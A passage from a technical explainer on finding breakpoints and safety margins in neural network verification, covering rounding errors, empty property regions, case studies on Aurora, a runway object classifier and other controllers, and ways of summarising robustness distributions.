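The simplest remedy is to subtract a small fixed allowance from the margin, such as claiming 0.09999 after verifying 0.1. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, explain that the error depends on the number of inputs and operations, and report that even an allowance of 0.1 can be too small. They also attacked an unmodified digit classifier and found misclassified images within the certified distance for up to 15% of the images tested. The misclassified images were only just inside that distance, and the rate was lower when Jin and colleagues ruled out rounding error in measuring the distance itself.

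Murray calculates the allowance instead. The method bounds, layer by layer, how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region, and certifies an image only if its lead also covers that amount. It rejected every false certificate that the earlier attacks had found. In single precision, the share of certified images fell from 95.7% to 95.5% for the digit classifier and from 46.1% to 18.9% for the photograph classifier. Using measurements from a double-precision run of the network raised the 18.9% to 33.0%. In half precision, the method certified no images.

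Other remedies change the arithmetic. Jin and colleagues compute the certified distance with intervals whose lower ends always round down and upper ends always round up, which accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron outputs to coarsely spaced values, so that the verifier and the deployed network compute exactly the same numbers. The network then has to be trained and verified with those restrictions, which researchers have studied less.

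Verifiers can also check the program that runs the network, with its actual arithmetic, but current tools do this poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. Among the ESBMC configurations that gave no wrong answers, the best solved 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another tool, CBMC, gave 371 correct verdicts in one configuration, but also 121 incorrect ones.

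For a small policy, an easy precaution is to attack the deployed program itself at the Proven end of the bracket. If the attack succeeds, the margin is too large, though a failed attack does not prove that the margin is correct.

### Breakpoints created by an empty region

A property about an empty region is vacuously true of every network. Verifiers return Proven for it because the region contains no counterexample.

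Suppose a Mountain Car policy accelerates left at position -0.40, at a velocity where the property forbids it. The user tries to relax the property by raising the left end of the position interval, [-0.60, -0.40], and searches up to -0.30. The verdict is Falsified for left ends up to -0.40, but Proven at -0.39 because the interval is then empty. Bisection converges on -0.40 and reports a margin of -0.20.

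That number is just the width of the interval, and every policy that fails at -0.40 would get it. The policy has no true breakpoint here, so the error makes it look better than it is. In this case the false breakpoint is easy to recognise because it coincides with the other end of the interval.

The problem can be harder to notice in a property over several steps. For example, a property might cover only runs in which the car starts between -0.60 and -0.40 and is beyond 0.5 one step later. The car can move at most 0.07 per step, so there are no such runs and every policy passes.

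One extra verifier call detects an empty region. The user keeps the pre-condition but replaces the post-condition with one that no output can meet, such as "N(x) is both above 1 and below 0". The verdict should be Falsified if the region contains any input, so a Proven verdict means the region is empty.

### What to report with a margin

A useful report gives both ends of the bracket and the settings that affect them. It also names the type of search, because bisection can miss breakpoints in a family that isn't nested.

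It is easy to leave out which arithmetic a result assumes. Users could not specify the type of number in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard format for writing properties, but they can in version 2.0. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) also stress recording the versions of the property and network formats, which people sometimes omit. Jia and Rinard ask developers of verifiers that account for rounding to state which implementations of a network their guarantees cover.

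For the search with unknown verdicts, and a requirement that t reach at least 2, a report could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | N(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to t |
| Bracket | Proven at t = 2.25, Falsified at t = 2.9375, counterexample attached |
| Margin | At least +0.25, less than +0.9375 |
| Precision | 0.1 |
| Unknown verdicts | Five, from t = 2.3125 to t = 2.875 |
| Verifier | Name, version and settings; complete |
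| Time limit | Ten minutes per call, on a named machine |
| Arithmetic | Verifier in double precision with no allowance for rounding; policy in single precision on a named processor |
| Search type | Bisection on a nested family, with no empty regions |

Another person can check this bracket without repeating the search, using one verifier call for the Proven end and one run of the network on the counterexample for the Falsified end.

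## What have such searches found in real systems?

Yang and colleagues tried breakpoint search on Aurora, the network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora has to use the available capacity without sending so fast that packets of data queue up or get lost. At each step it receives three measurements for each of the last ten steps, 30 numbers in all:

- Latency inflation is the rate at which the delay is changing. It is 0 when the delay is steady.
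- Latency ratio is the current delay divided by the lowest delay so far, so it can't be less than 1.
- Send ratio is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive. It is 1 if every packet arrives and 2 if half of them do.

Aurora outputs one number, which raises the sending rate if positive, lowers it if negative, and leaves it unchanged if 0. Amir and colleagues describe the network as having one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons, which is small enough for a complete verifier to handle.

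Researchers verify variants of the original Aurora network, adapted to suit the verifiers. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) introduced whiRL, a tool for verifying learned controllers. They asked readers to take its negative results "with a grain of salt" because some of the systems they studied have extra rules that override the network, and because more training might remove the failures.

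### Four verdicts and a correction

Yang and colleagues used Reinfier to recheck four properties from the work on whiRL. In all four, delays are steady and close to their minimum, with latency inflation between -0.01 and 0.01 and latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01. "No loss" means a send ratio of 1, and "heavy loss" means send ratios between 2 and 100.

| Conditions | Aurora should | Reinfier | whiRL |
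|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | eventually change its rate | Proven | Proven |
| No loss | eventually raise its rate | Falsified | Falsified |
| Heavy loss | lower its rate at the next step | Falsified | Falsified |
| Heavy loss | eventually lower its rate | Falsified | Proven |

Heavy loss with low delay occurs on links with small buffers, which drop excess packets instead of queueing them.

The tools disagree on the last property. Yang and colleagues attribute whiRL's verdict to an incorrect encoding of the property, and say that whiRL's developers confirmed the verdict was wrong. It appears to be one that Amir and colleagues reported as a proof for runs of any length, after about 4.5 hours of computing. A verifier can give the right answer for the property as encoded even if the encoding doesn't match what the user meant. Allowing for rounding or unknown verdicts wouldn't catch such an error,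 but a second team's independent encoding caught this one.

Researchers have encoded "eventually" in different ways. Eliyahu and colleagues look for a run that returns to an earlier state without the desired action occurring, since the system could then repeat the loop forever. Yang and colleagues instead require that no state repeats. A counterexample to their version shows that Aurora can go a certain number of steps without slowing down, which doesn't by itself prove that it will never slow down.

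Published results for the second property also conflict. Amir and colleagues say they proved that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions, but Yang and colleagues list the result as "Falsified" for both tools. Slides by Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties, so Amir and colleagues may have proved the weaker property and described it as the stronger one.

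### How much loss does it take?

Yang and colleagues turned the two heavy-loss properties into four templates to find how bad conditions must be before Aurora reliably slows down. The Falsified verdicts for heavy loss don't show this. The margins below follow from the templates' breakpoints.

| Requirement | Number varied | Required value | Breakpoint | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the rate at the next step | Lowest send ratio | 2 | 50.11 | -48.11 |
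| Eventually lower the rate | Lowest send ratio | 2 | 50.11 | -48.11 |
| Keep the output below a limit | The limit | 0 | 86 | -86 |
| Lower the rate at the next step | Lowest latency ratio | 1 | 98.07 | -97.07 |

According to the first row, Aurora is certain to slow down at the next step only if all ten send ratios are between 50.11 and 100. At 50.11, only 2% of packets arrive, so the guarantee starts at about 98% loss, whereas the original property required it from 50%. Below the breakpoint, Aurora may still slow down in most cases, but it won't for at least one combination of inputs.

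An earlier experiment suggests an explanation for these results other than Aurora ignoring any loss below 98%. In 2021, Amir and colleagues used bisection to find what they called Aurora's "tipping point". They fixed an upper limit P on the send ratio and searched for the lowest value L such that Aurora always slows down when all ten send ratios are between L and P. The search in the first row is the same, with P set to 100.

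They ran it on several Aurora networks trained on the same data to a similar average reward. For some of these networks, the result depended only on the ratio of L to P. In every failure they found for these networks, the highest send ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. In Yang and colleagues' result, 100 divided by 50.11 is almost exactly 2.

The network's structure could explain this. If the constant terms in a ReLU network are negligible, doubling all its inputs doubles its output and leaves the sign unchanged. The latency inputs, which are close to 0 and 1, are also small next to send ratios of 50 to 100. Whether Aurora slows down would then depend mainly on the relative sizes of the ten send ratios.

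If so, the breakpoint of 50.11 comes largely from setting the upper limit at 100, and an upper limit of 60 would give a breakpoint near 30. Aurora might respond correctly to a steady send ratio of 10 and fail only when the ratio varies a lot within the ten steps. Repeating the search with a different upper limit would test this.

Other networks that Amir and colleagues trained failed once send ratios rose above a fixed value, regardless of the proportion. The search revealed this difference between policies that had earned similar rewards in training.

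The breakpoint of 86 is an output margin, meaning that Aurora may respond to heavy packet loss with an output as high as about 86, even though any positive output is wrong in that situation. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) gives Aurora's update rule, in which a positive output a multiplies the sending rate by 1 + αa, where α is a constant. With α = 0.025, for example, an output of 86 would more than triple the sending rate while at least half the packets were being lost.

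The breakpoint of 98.07 can't belong to the property as printed, which restricts the latency ratio to the interval [var, 1.01] and varies var from 1 to 100. The interval is empty once var exceeds 1.01, so the property is vacuously true for all larger values and the verdict can't change at 98.07. If the upper end should have been 100, the result would mean that Aurora is certain to slow down only when delays are at least 98 times their minimum. That reading matches Yang and colleagues' comment that the rate falls only when the latency ratio is very high, but the printed table doesn't confirm it.

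The search found the same breakpoint, 50.11, for the safety requirement, to slow down at the next step, and the liveness requirement, to slow down eventually. One possible reason is that the two requirements are the same statement when the verification depth is one step. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the safety requirement is stricter. This is correct in general, because a policy that always slows down also eventually does, but the search found no difference for this network.

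### Explaining decisions with breakpoints

The same search can help explain a policy's decisions. Yang and colleagues used it to map where a property holds, find the smallest change that reverses a verdict, and rank inputs by influence.

Each map varies two parameters and colours each combination green if the property held and red if it failed. In one map, the parameters are the lower ends of latency inflation and latency ratio. Raising either one relaxes the property, so the map has a single boundary. The other three maps move a single point or a tiny window across the inputs, so safe and unsafe areas can form any pattern. One of these has a safe zone in the middle and failures on both sides.

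Another map covers latency ratios from 0 to 5, and its reference input has a latency ratio of 0.5. Since a latency ratio can't be below 1, a fifth of the map and the reference input describe situations that can't occur. Yang and colleagues recognise this problem in a separate robustness test, where they call a send ratio below 1 unrealistic.

To find the smallest change that reverses a verdict, they searched over all three types of input and measured the straight-line distance.

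| Question | Change in latency inflation, latency ratio, send ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| When does Aurora always slow down under high delay and loss? | 0.60, 0.40, 0.87 | 1.130 |
| When might Aurora stop adjusting its rate in excellent conditions? | 0.00, 0.10, 0.17 | 0.199 |
| When does an output of -1.119 become positive? | 2.20, 1.20, 0.16 | 2.511 |
| When does an output of 7.275 become negative? | 0.40, 0.90, 0.92 | 1.348 |

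In the first row, the changes raise the lower ends of the three input intervals, which can only relax the property, so the verdict must change from Falsified to Proven. With latency inflation of at least 0.60 and a latency ratio of at least 1.40, Aurora always slows down for send ratios from 2.87 to 100. When delays stay low, the guarantee starts only at a send ratio of 50.11. Aurora therefore seems to rely heavily on delay to recognise congestion, and a link with small buffers doesn't provide that signal.

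The input that reverses the verdict at a distance of 0.199 may be impossible, because the search widened each interval in both directions and so also admitted latency ratios down to 0.90 and send ratios down to 0.83. The short distance therefore may not show that Aurora could get stuck when conditions are only slightly less than excellent. Keeping both ratios at 1 or above would give a more useful distance.

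The table for the 2.511 result lists the original input as (2, 2, 10) but centres the search on (0, 1, 1), so it is unclear which point the distance is measured from. UINT, an earlier tool for explaining learned network controllers, returned the same changes for this question and nearly the same ones for the 1.348 result. This agreement makes an error in the search itself less likely, though both tools may have used the same starting points.

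Yang and colleagues ranked the inputs by importance and by sensitivity. Importance is the inverse of an input margin, so a type of input ranks higher when a smaller change to it is enough to shift the output by a set amount. Sensitivity is how far the output can move when one type of input changes by a set amount, which comes from an output breakpoint.

They applied both measures at four starting points, with set amounts of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Latency inflation ranked first on both measures. The order of the other two inputs in the importance ranking depended on the starting point.

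For small changes, the two measures agree almost automatically, though Yang and colleagues treat the agreement as reassuring. A ReLU network is linear near most points in its input space. If its output changes by K per unit of an input, it takes an input change of 0.01/K to shift the output by 0.01, and an input change of 0.01 shifts the output by 0.01K. Both measures therefore rank the inputs by K.

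The ranking also depends on units. A change of 0.1 may matter much more in latency inflation, which is 0 on a steady connection, than in the send ratio, which can reach 100.

### An aircraft's view of the runway

Airbus has been developing image classifiers to help pilots notice obstacles while taxiing. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used Marabou to measure how much disturbance one of these networks tolerates. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and sorts 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. The network is a prototype that Airbus doesn't intend to use in real aircraft.

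Elboher and colleagues tested three kinds of disturbance on the correctly classified images:

- Noise changes every pixel independently by up to ε.
- Brightness adds the same amount, up to β in either direction, to every pixel.
- Contrast multiplies each pixel's distance from an average grey by the same factor, between 1 - γ and 1 + γ.

Verifiers usually accept a separate range for each input. This suits noise but not brightness, which must change every pixel by the same amount. Elboher and colleagues therefore added a layer in front of the network that takes one extra input, b, and adds it to every pixel. They could then test brightness by letting only b vary, from -β to β, or test noise and brightness together by giving each pixel its own range as well.

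They combined five levels of noise with six of brightness and searched the resulting grid with a version of the staircase walk. If the verifier returned "unknown", the program marked that combination as undecided and bisected the rest of the column. The program inferred 59% of the results from verdicts on weaker or stricter combinations, without calling the verifier. By comparison, bisection over nine levels avoided 62% of verifier calls.

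The computing limits were generous, at 6.25 hours per call and 80 hours per image. For noise and brightness, 48 images exceeded the 80-hour limit, leaving 1,097 images. The table gives results for one disturbance at a time.

| Disturbance | Proven | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |
| Brightness 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
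| Brightness 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because weather and time of day affect brightness and contrast unpredictably, but engineers can partly reduce camera noise.

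However, the order of noise and brightness was certain in advance, because no network can tolerate more noise than brightness change on the same image. Adding 0.1 to every pixel is one of the many changes that noise of 0.1 allows. Much the same holds for contrast. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a contrast change of γ moves no pixel by more than about 0.74γ, given the average grey of 0.2585 that they used.

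A brightness change of 0.5 is ten times as large as noise of 0.05, but the verifier proved the classifier safe against the brightness change on 87% of the images and against the noise on only 21%. This gap at least partly reflects the network itself. Undecided calls can't explain all of it, because the classifier was definitely unsafe against the noise on 30% of the images.

The noise levels were too coarse to give useful margins for most images. For the 325 images that failed at 0.05, the search shows only that the critical epsilon is below 0.05, and for another 537 it doesn't show even that. Smaller levels would have produced narrower brackets and probably faster calls. At noise of 0.1, the few successful proofs averaged 31 minutes, while proofs for brightness alone took less than a minute and a half.

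### Checking a policy across its operating range

The runway study measures margins around individual images whose correct labels are known. A controller often has no agreed correct action to test against, but engineers may still know how its actions should compare in two related situations. Zangooei and colleagues built diffRL to check such comparisons across a wide range of inputs.

The tool gives two copies of the same policy slightly different inputs, x and x + s, and asks a verifier whether their actions can differ in a forbidden way. The general property is

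*f(N(x), N(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in X and every allowed change s*

where X is the operating range, f compares the two actions, and d is the tolerance. For a robustness property, s can change every input slightly and f is the size of the difference between the actions. For a monotonicity property, s moves one kind of input in one direction and f measures any movement of the action in the wrong direction.

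One monotonicity property for Aurora requires that it not switch from raising its rate to lowering it if a larger share of packets gets through. This tests the kind of sensible behaviour that Yang and colleagues meant to check with their intuitiveness examination, and an erratic network can fail it.

When a policy chooses from a list of actions, diffRL makes a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. For example, Pensieve chooses one of six quality levels for streaming video. If the connection gets faster, Pensieve shouldn't lower the quality by three levels or more. Six pairs would break this rule, so diffRL runs six queries, each checking whether any input in the range can produce one of the pairs. The property holds if none of the pairs can occur. Splitting the property up this way involves no approximation.

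Zangooei and colleagues limited each query to ten minutes and tried up to three solvers: Marabou, α,β-CROWN and the general-purpose optimiser Gurobi. Their version of Aurora was retrained with nine inputs, covering three steps instead of ten, and with wider hidden layers of 128 neurons. They allowed input changes of up to 0.01 and checked robustness and two monotonicity properties, one for packet delivery and one for delay.

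| Part of each input's range | Marabou | Gurobi | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Proven | Proven | Proven |
| 100% | unknown | Falsified | unknown |

The results were the same for all three properties, so six of the 18 were unknown. Someone using only Marabou or α,β-CROWN would have learned nothing about the full range within the time limit.

In this experiment, Aurora outputs the average of a probability distribution, and the system draws the action from that distribution. The properties count a reversal only if the two averages are on opposite sides of zero and each is at least half a standard deviation from it. At that minimum distance, independent draws from the two distributions would have the same reversed signs as the averages nearly half the time.

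The proven region spans the central 70% of the range of each of the nine inputs, so it covers only about 4% (0.7⁹) of the operating range by volume. The failures lie somewhere outside it.

Zangooei and colleagues checked only fixed percentages, but a breakpoint search could vary the percentage, because a wider range contains every narrower one around the same centre. Given their results for 70% and 100%, four more definite verdicts per property would locate each breakpoint to within two percentage points. Some of those solver calls might be slow, since two of the three solvers failed even on the full range.

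Zangooei and colleagues compared two Pensieve networks, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters, that earned nearly identical rewards during training. The smaller network produced about 45% fewer unknown verdicts on the rule about faster connections. Choosing it would make the policy easier to verify with little loss of performance. For about 60% of the queries resolved on the larger network, only one of the two solvers that could handle Pensieve finished in time.

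Some queries that the solvers had proved safe for an early version of the larger network became unsafe after more training. A margin measured during training therefore applies only to the version tested, even if the reward keeps rising.

The most striking failure was in CMARS, a policy that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In a lightly loaded network, a version that chooses among 30 levels of capacity gave one group 3 units. Changing the inputs by no more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation to 29. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that such situations were rare in the training data and that ordinary performance measures would probably miss the problem.

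## How are the breakpoints of many inputs combined into one score?

A critical epsilon describes a network only near one input. Near another input, the network may tolerate ten times as much disturbance, or almost none. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers would ideally understand a network's robustness around every relevant input. To compare two networks, they also have to reduce hundreds of breakpoints to one number, and how they do this can change which network looks safer.

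### Robust accuracy

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which the network keeps the correct answer under every disturbance up to a fixed size ε. Computing it takes one verifier call per input and no search. Researchers still rely on it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness as the share of inputs that are certifiably robust. *FocusBranch* (2026), which covers attacks on a few pixels of an image, gives separate results for three, four, five and six pixels.

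Bosman and colleagues object to robust accuracy on three grounds. Someone has to choose ε beforehand, perhaps without knowing what size is acceptable. The score doesn't show how much disturbance any particular input tolerates. And two networks with similar scores can differ widely in robustness, because an input that barely tolerates a disturbance of size ε counts the same as one that tolerates much more.

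Some invented critical epsilons for ten inputs show the problem.

| Network | Critical epsilons, smallest first |
|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.01, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 |
| B | 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 |

At ε = 0.04, both networks have a robust accuracy of 80%. But six of the eight inputs on which B is still robust fail at any larger ε, while A's eight have breakpoints between 0.05 and 0.12. At ε = 0.02, B's robust accuracy is 100% and A's is 80%. At ε = 0.05, A's is still 80%, but B's is 20%.

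### The distribution of critical epsilons

Bosman and colleagues propose reporting the whole distribution instead. If F(ε) is the share of inputs with a critical epsilon below ε, then

*robust accuracy at ε = 1 - F(ε)*

so a single curve gives the robust accuracy at every size. The cost is a search for each input instead of one call.

They measured these curves for the 12 digit classifiers from their k-binary search experiment, using 100 training images and 100 test images. They left out any image that a network misclassified without a disturbance. On the training images, one network had a robust accuracy of 100% at ε = 0.012, a disturbance size that many studies use, and another had 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first network's robust accuracy fell to 49% and the second's to 66%.

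*A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two networks on nearly 1,000 images each. The networks scored 94.8% and 93.9% at 0.012, and 40.4% and 71.9% at 0.04. With this many images, the difference at 0.012 could easily be chance but the difference at 0.04 could not, so a benchmark that tested only 0.012 would miss a real difference between the networks.

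For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical epsilons were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most inputs then have fairly small critical epsilons and a few have much larger ones. If this held in general, an engineer could fit the curve to a sample of inputs and estimate how many other inputs have critical epsilons below any given size. The evidence is weaker than "11 of 12" suggests, because with about 100 images the statistical test detects only large departures from the curve. When Bosman and colleagues measured 400 more images for five of the networks, the test rejected the log-normal shape. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples and for values that come in steps. The log-normal curve is probably a useful approximation.

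They also found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks, and suggest that the training images alone are enough to assess a network. But the average critical epsilon was up to 11% lower on the test images for ten of the networks, and the same for the other two. This may be because the test images, which were much the same for all 12 networks, were slightly harder. With the larger samples, Bosman, Münz and colleagues did find a significant difference for one of their three networks, so it is safer to measure on inputs the network hasn't seen.

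An image that is fragile for one network isn't always fragile for another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical epsilon for each network and compared the rankings in pairs, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, and pairs ranged from 0.13 to 0.82. A list of fragile inputs found with one network is therefore a poor substitute for testing another network.

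Bosman, Münz and colleagues also took 100 images of each digit and found that the distributions differed significantly between most digits. One network could be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different digit, which an overall score doesn't show.

### Robust training and larger networks

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, raised the whole distribution of critical epsilons. For one digit classifier, the average critical epsilon on test images rose from 0.073 to 0.223 with a fast, one-step method of altering the training inputs, and to 0.290 with a slower, multi-step method.

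The multi-step method looks better because the distribution leaves out misclassified images. The network trained with the one-step method classified all 100 test images correctly, and the other classified only 77 correctly. If every misclassified image counts as 0, both networks average about 0.22. Reports of a critical epsilon distribution should therefore include the ordinary accuracy, because misclassifying difficult inputs can improve a network's distribution.

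For colour photographs and traffic signs, verification took too much computation to produce precise distributions. In one seven-layer traffic-sign classifier with ordinary training, the Proven ends of the brackets averaged 0.007 and the average width was 0.010, so the true average breakpoint could be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.017. After multi-step adversarial training, the range was 0.015 to 0.044. The two ranges overlap, so these averages alone don't show that the training helped. For the traffic-sign classifiers with convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, at least 85% of the test images had a failed call inside the bracket.

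### A low quantile as the score

A curve is hard to use when someone has to pick one network out of 20. The simplest summary is the average critical epsilon, but a few very tolerant inputs can raise it and make up for several fragile ones. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, propose a low quantile instead. The user chooses a small share σ of inputs that may fail, such as 0.05, and the robustness margin is the size ε_σ for which

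*F(ε_σ) = σ*

The robustness margin ε_σ is itself a breakpoint. With σ = 0.05, it is the largest disturbance ε for which "at least 95% of inputs survive" is true. Robust accuracy instead measures the share of inputs that survive a fixed disturbance. To get a signed safety margin, the user takes ε_σ and subtracts the disturbance that the network has to tolerate.

With ten inputs, σ = 0.1 allows one to fail, so the robustness margin is the second-smallest critical epsilon. With σ = 0.2, it is the third-smallest.

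| Score | Network A | Network B | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.070 | 0.040 | A |
| Robust accuracy at 0.02 | 80% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 0.04 | 80% | 80% | tie |
| Robust accuracy at 0.05 | 80% | 20% | A |
| Robustness margin, σ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | B |
| Robustness margin, σ = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | A |

Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that σ is easier to choose than ε, because engineers already set acceptable failure rates in many fields. That seems right, but the robustness margin, like robust accuracy, is a single point on the curve, so the ranking can still depend on the choice of σ, as in the last two rows. The choice also matters for real networks. They found that the two digit classifiers with robust accuracies of 40.4% and 71.9% at ε = 0.04 were equally robust at σ = 0.05.

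Finding that point can take fewer verifier calls than measuring the whole curve. Suppose the user has 100 inputs and allows five to fail. The target is then the sixth-smallest critical epsilon. If one call per input at ε = 0.02 returns Proven for 94 inputs and Falsified for six, the target is below 0.02, and only the six failing inputs need more calls.

### How many inputs does the estimate need?

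The tested inputs are only a sample, so Kielhöfer and colleagues give two ways to calculate a confidence interval for the robustness margin.

The non-parametric estimator makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It sorts the n measured critical epsilons and takes two of them as the ends of the interval. The number of inputs that fall below the true σ-quantile follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability σ, which determines which two values to take. For σ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the interval runs from the 2nd-smallest to the 11th-smallest value with 100 inputs, and from the 5th to the 17th with 200.

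With few inputs, this interval falls short of the intended confidence. Its lower end can't be below the smallest measured value, so the interval misses the true quantile if every measured value lies above it. With 20 inputs, the chance of this is 36% (0.95²⁰), and it takes 72 inputs to bring it down to the intended 2.5%. A smaller σ requires more inputs, such as 368 at σ = 0.01.

The parametric estimator assumes a log-normal distribution. It takes the logarithms of the critical epsilons and calculates their mean m and standard deviation s. In a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the estimate for σ = 0.05 is

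*ε_σ = exp(m - 1.645·s)*

The interval around the estimate comes from a noncentral t distribution, which accounts for uncertainty in both m and s. For example, if 100 inputs have a typical critical epsilon, exp(m), of 0.06 and s is 0.5, the estimate is 0.026 and the 95% interval is about 0.022 to 0.030.

Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the estimators on three digit classifiers. For each network, they drew samples of 10 to 850 values from about 1,000 critical epsilons, repeating each sample size 1,000 times. When one network was more robust than another, the non-parametric estimator needed at least 200 inputs to identify it reliably, and the parametric one needed about 100. With too few inputs, the two networks' intervals usually overlapped, so the comparison was inconclusive rather than wrong. But with fewer than 20 inputs, the non-parametric estimator often rated one of two equally robust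 networks as more robust.

These sample sizes apply to σ = 0.05 and to the differences between these networks. Smaller differences would take more inputs to detect. The parametric estimator needs fewer inputs because it assumes a log-normal distribution, but most of the distributions that Bosman and colleagues tested for adversarially trained digit classifiers weren't log-normal. The non-parametric estimator is therefore safer for a network trained to be robust.

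Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend adding inputs until the two intervals no longer overlap. This saves computation, but checking after every addition makes it more likely that the intervals will separate by chance. Choosing the number of inputs in advance keeps the risk of error closer to the stated level.

### From images to the states of a policy

To calculate any of these scores, the user must first choose reference states. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks a drone controller's robustness around each point in the training data. The user can also run the policy and record the states it visits. Two policies then visit different states, so a difference in their scores may come from the states rather than from the policies' tolerance of disturbances. Testing both policies on the same states avoids this, but some of those states may never occur in practice.

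States also have no correct labels, so the natural reference is the action the policy takes without a disturbance. A bad policy can then score very well. For example, a Mountain Car policy that always accelerates right never builds up enough speed to reach the flag, but no disturbance can change its action, so its critical epsilon is unlimited in every state. The score therefore has to be read together with the reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes a trade-off between the reward a policy is guaranteed to earn and the size of disturbance the guarantee covers.

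No published study appears to have used a complete verifier to measure the distribution of critical epsilons for a reinforcement-learning agent. The closest work, *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), uses a statistical method called randomized smoothing, which averages each action's score over 10,000 noisy copies of the state. The averaged scores change only gradually as the state changes, so the best action's lead over the runner-up gives a radius within which the action stays the same. With a chosen level of confidence, this radius is a lower bound on the critical epsilon of the averaged policy, not of the original network.

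Wu and colleagues calculated the radius at every step of ten 500-step runs and plotted the share of steps with at least a given radius. This plot is the policy's version of the robust accuracy curve. In the video game Pong, the radius rose and fell in a regular cycle. It was low while the ball flew towards the opponent and grew rapidly as the ball came back towards the agent. Two successive cycles each lasted about 80 steps, so a 500-step run contains only about six cycles.

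Neighbouring states in such a run are very similar, so 500 of them provide far less information than 500 separate images. Both of Kielhöfer and colleagues' estimators assume independent inputs, so their intervals would be too narrow. Taking one random state from each of 200 runs would avoid this.

Even with a quantile as low as σ = 0.05, a policy can have no margin in 5% of its states, or ten decisions in a run of 200, without this lowering its score. An image classifier's mistakes are separate from one another, but one wrong action by a policy can lead to a crash, and nearly every long run will include some of these states.

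The strictest alternative is to take the minimum. Wu and colleagues note that a disturbance smaller than the smallest radius along a run changes no action in that run, so in a predictable environment the agent earns the same reward as it would without the disturbance. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) goes further and defines a policy's robustness as the minimum over all states.

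Over a continuous range of states, however, that minimum is 0 for any policy that uses more than one discrete action. The policy has to switch from "left" to "right" somewhere, and next to that point a tiny disturbance is enough to change the action. This is often harmless, since both actions may be equally good there. Consistent with this, the radius in Pong was low when the agent had no critical action to take. A low quantile might therefore mostly reflect moments when the choice of action matters little.

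One remedy is to include only states in which the property forbids an action, and to measure how much disturbance it takes to make the policy choose that action. Bosman, Münz and colleagues did something similar with images of the digit 9, measuring how much disturbance it takes to turn them into each of the other digits. The distributions often differed significantly between target digits.

Wu and colleagues also combine the radii in a way that accounts for consequences. At each state, they calculate the size of disturbance at which the second-best action becomes possible, then the third-best, and so on. Suppose the second-best action becomes possible at 0.02 at one step of a run and only at higher values at every other step. Any disturbance below 0.02 leaves the run unchanged. At 0.02 and above, the program also follows the run in which the agent takes the second-best action at that step,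 and it adds more branches as the disturbance grows. The lowest total reward among all these runs is the guaranteed reward for that size of disturbance.

The score drops only when a changed action lowers the agent's reward. But each guarantee covers only one starting state, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues searched runs of 200 steps in two Atari games, and runs of only ten steps in a pole-balancing task and a driving simulation.

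## Does feeding the margin back into training give safer policies?

A margin shows how far a policy falls short, and training can use that number to set how strongly it pushes the policy towards safety. Yang and colleagues built Reintrainer to do this. In their tests on six control tasks, every policy it trained satisfied its property, while ordinary training succeeded on only three tasks. But they didn't compare how often policies pass with and without the margin, so the margin may not explain the difference.

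### How Reintrainer turns a gap into a penalty

Reintrainer repeats three stages:

1. **Training.** The agent practises the task. Reintrainer lowers the reward for each action that breaks the property, then updates the network.
2. **Verification.** Reinfier checks the properties. If it proves them all and the policy has stopped improving, training ends. Otherwise, Reinfier measures the gap.
3. **Interpretation.** Reinfier measures how strongly each input affects the output near the edges of the property's input region. Reintrainer uses these measurements and the gap to set the penalties for the next round.

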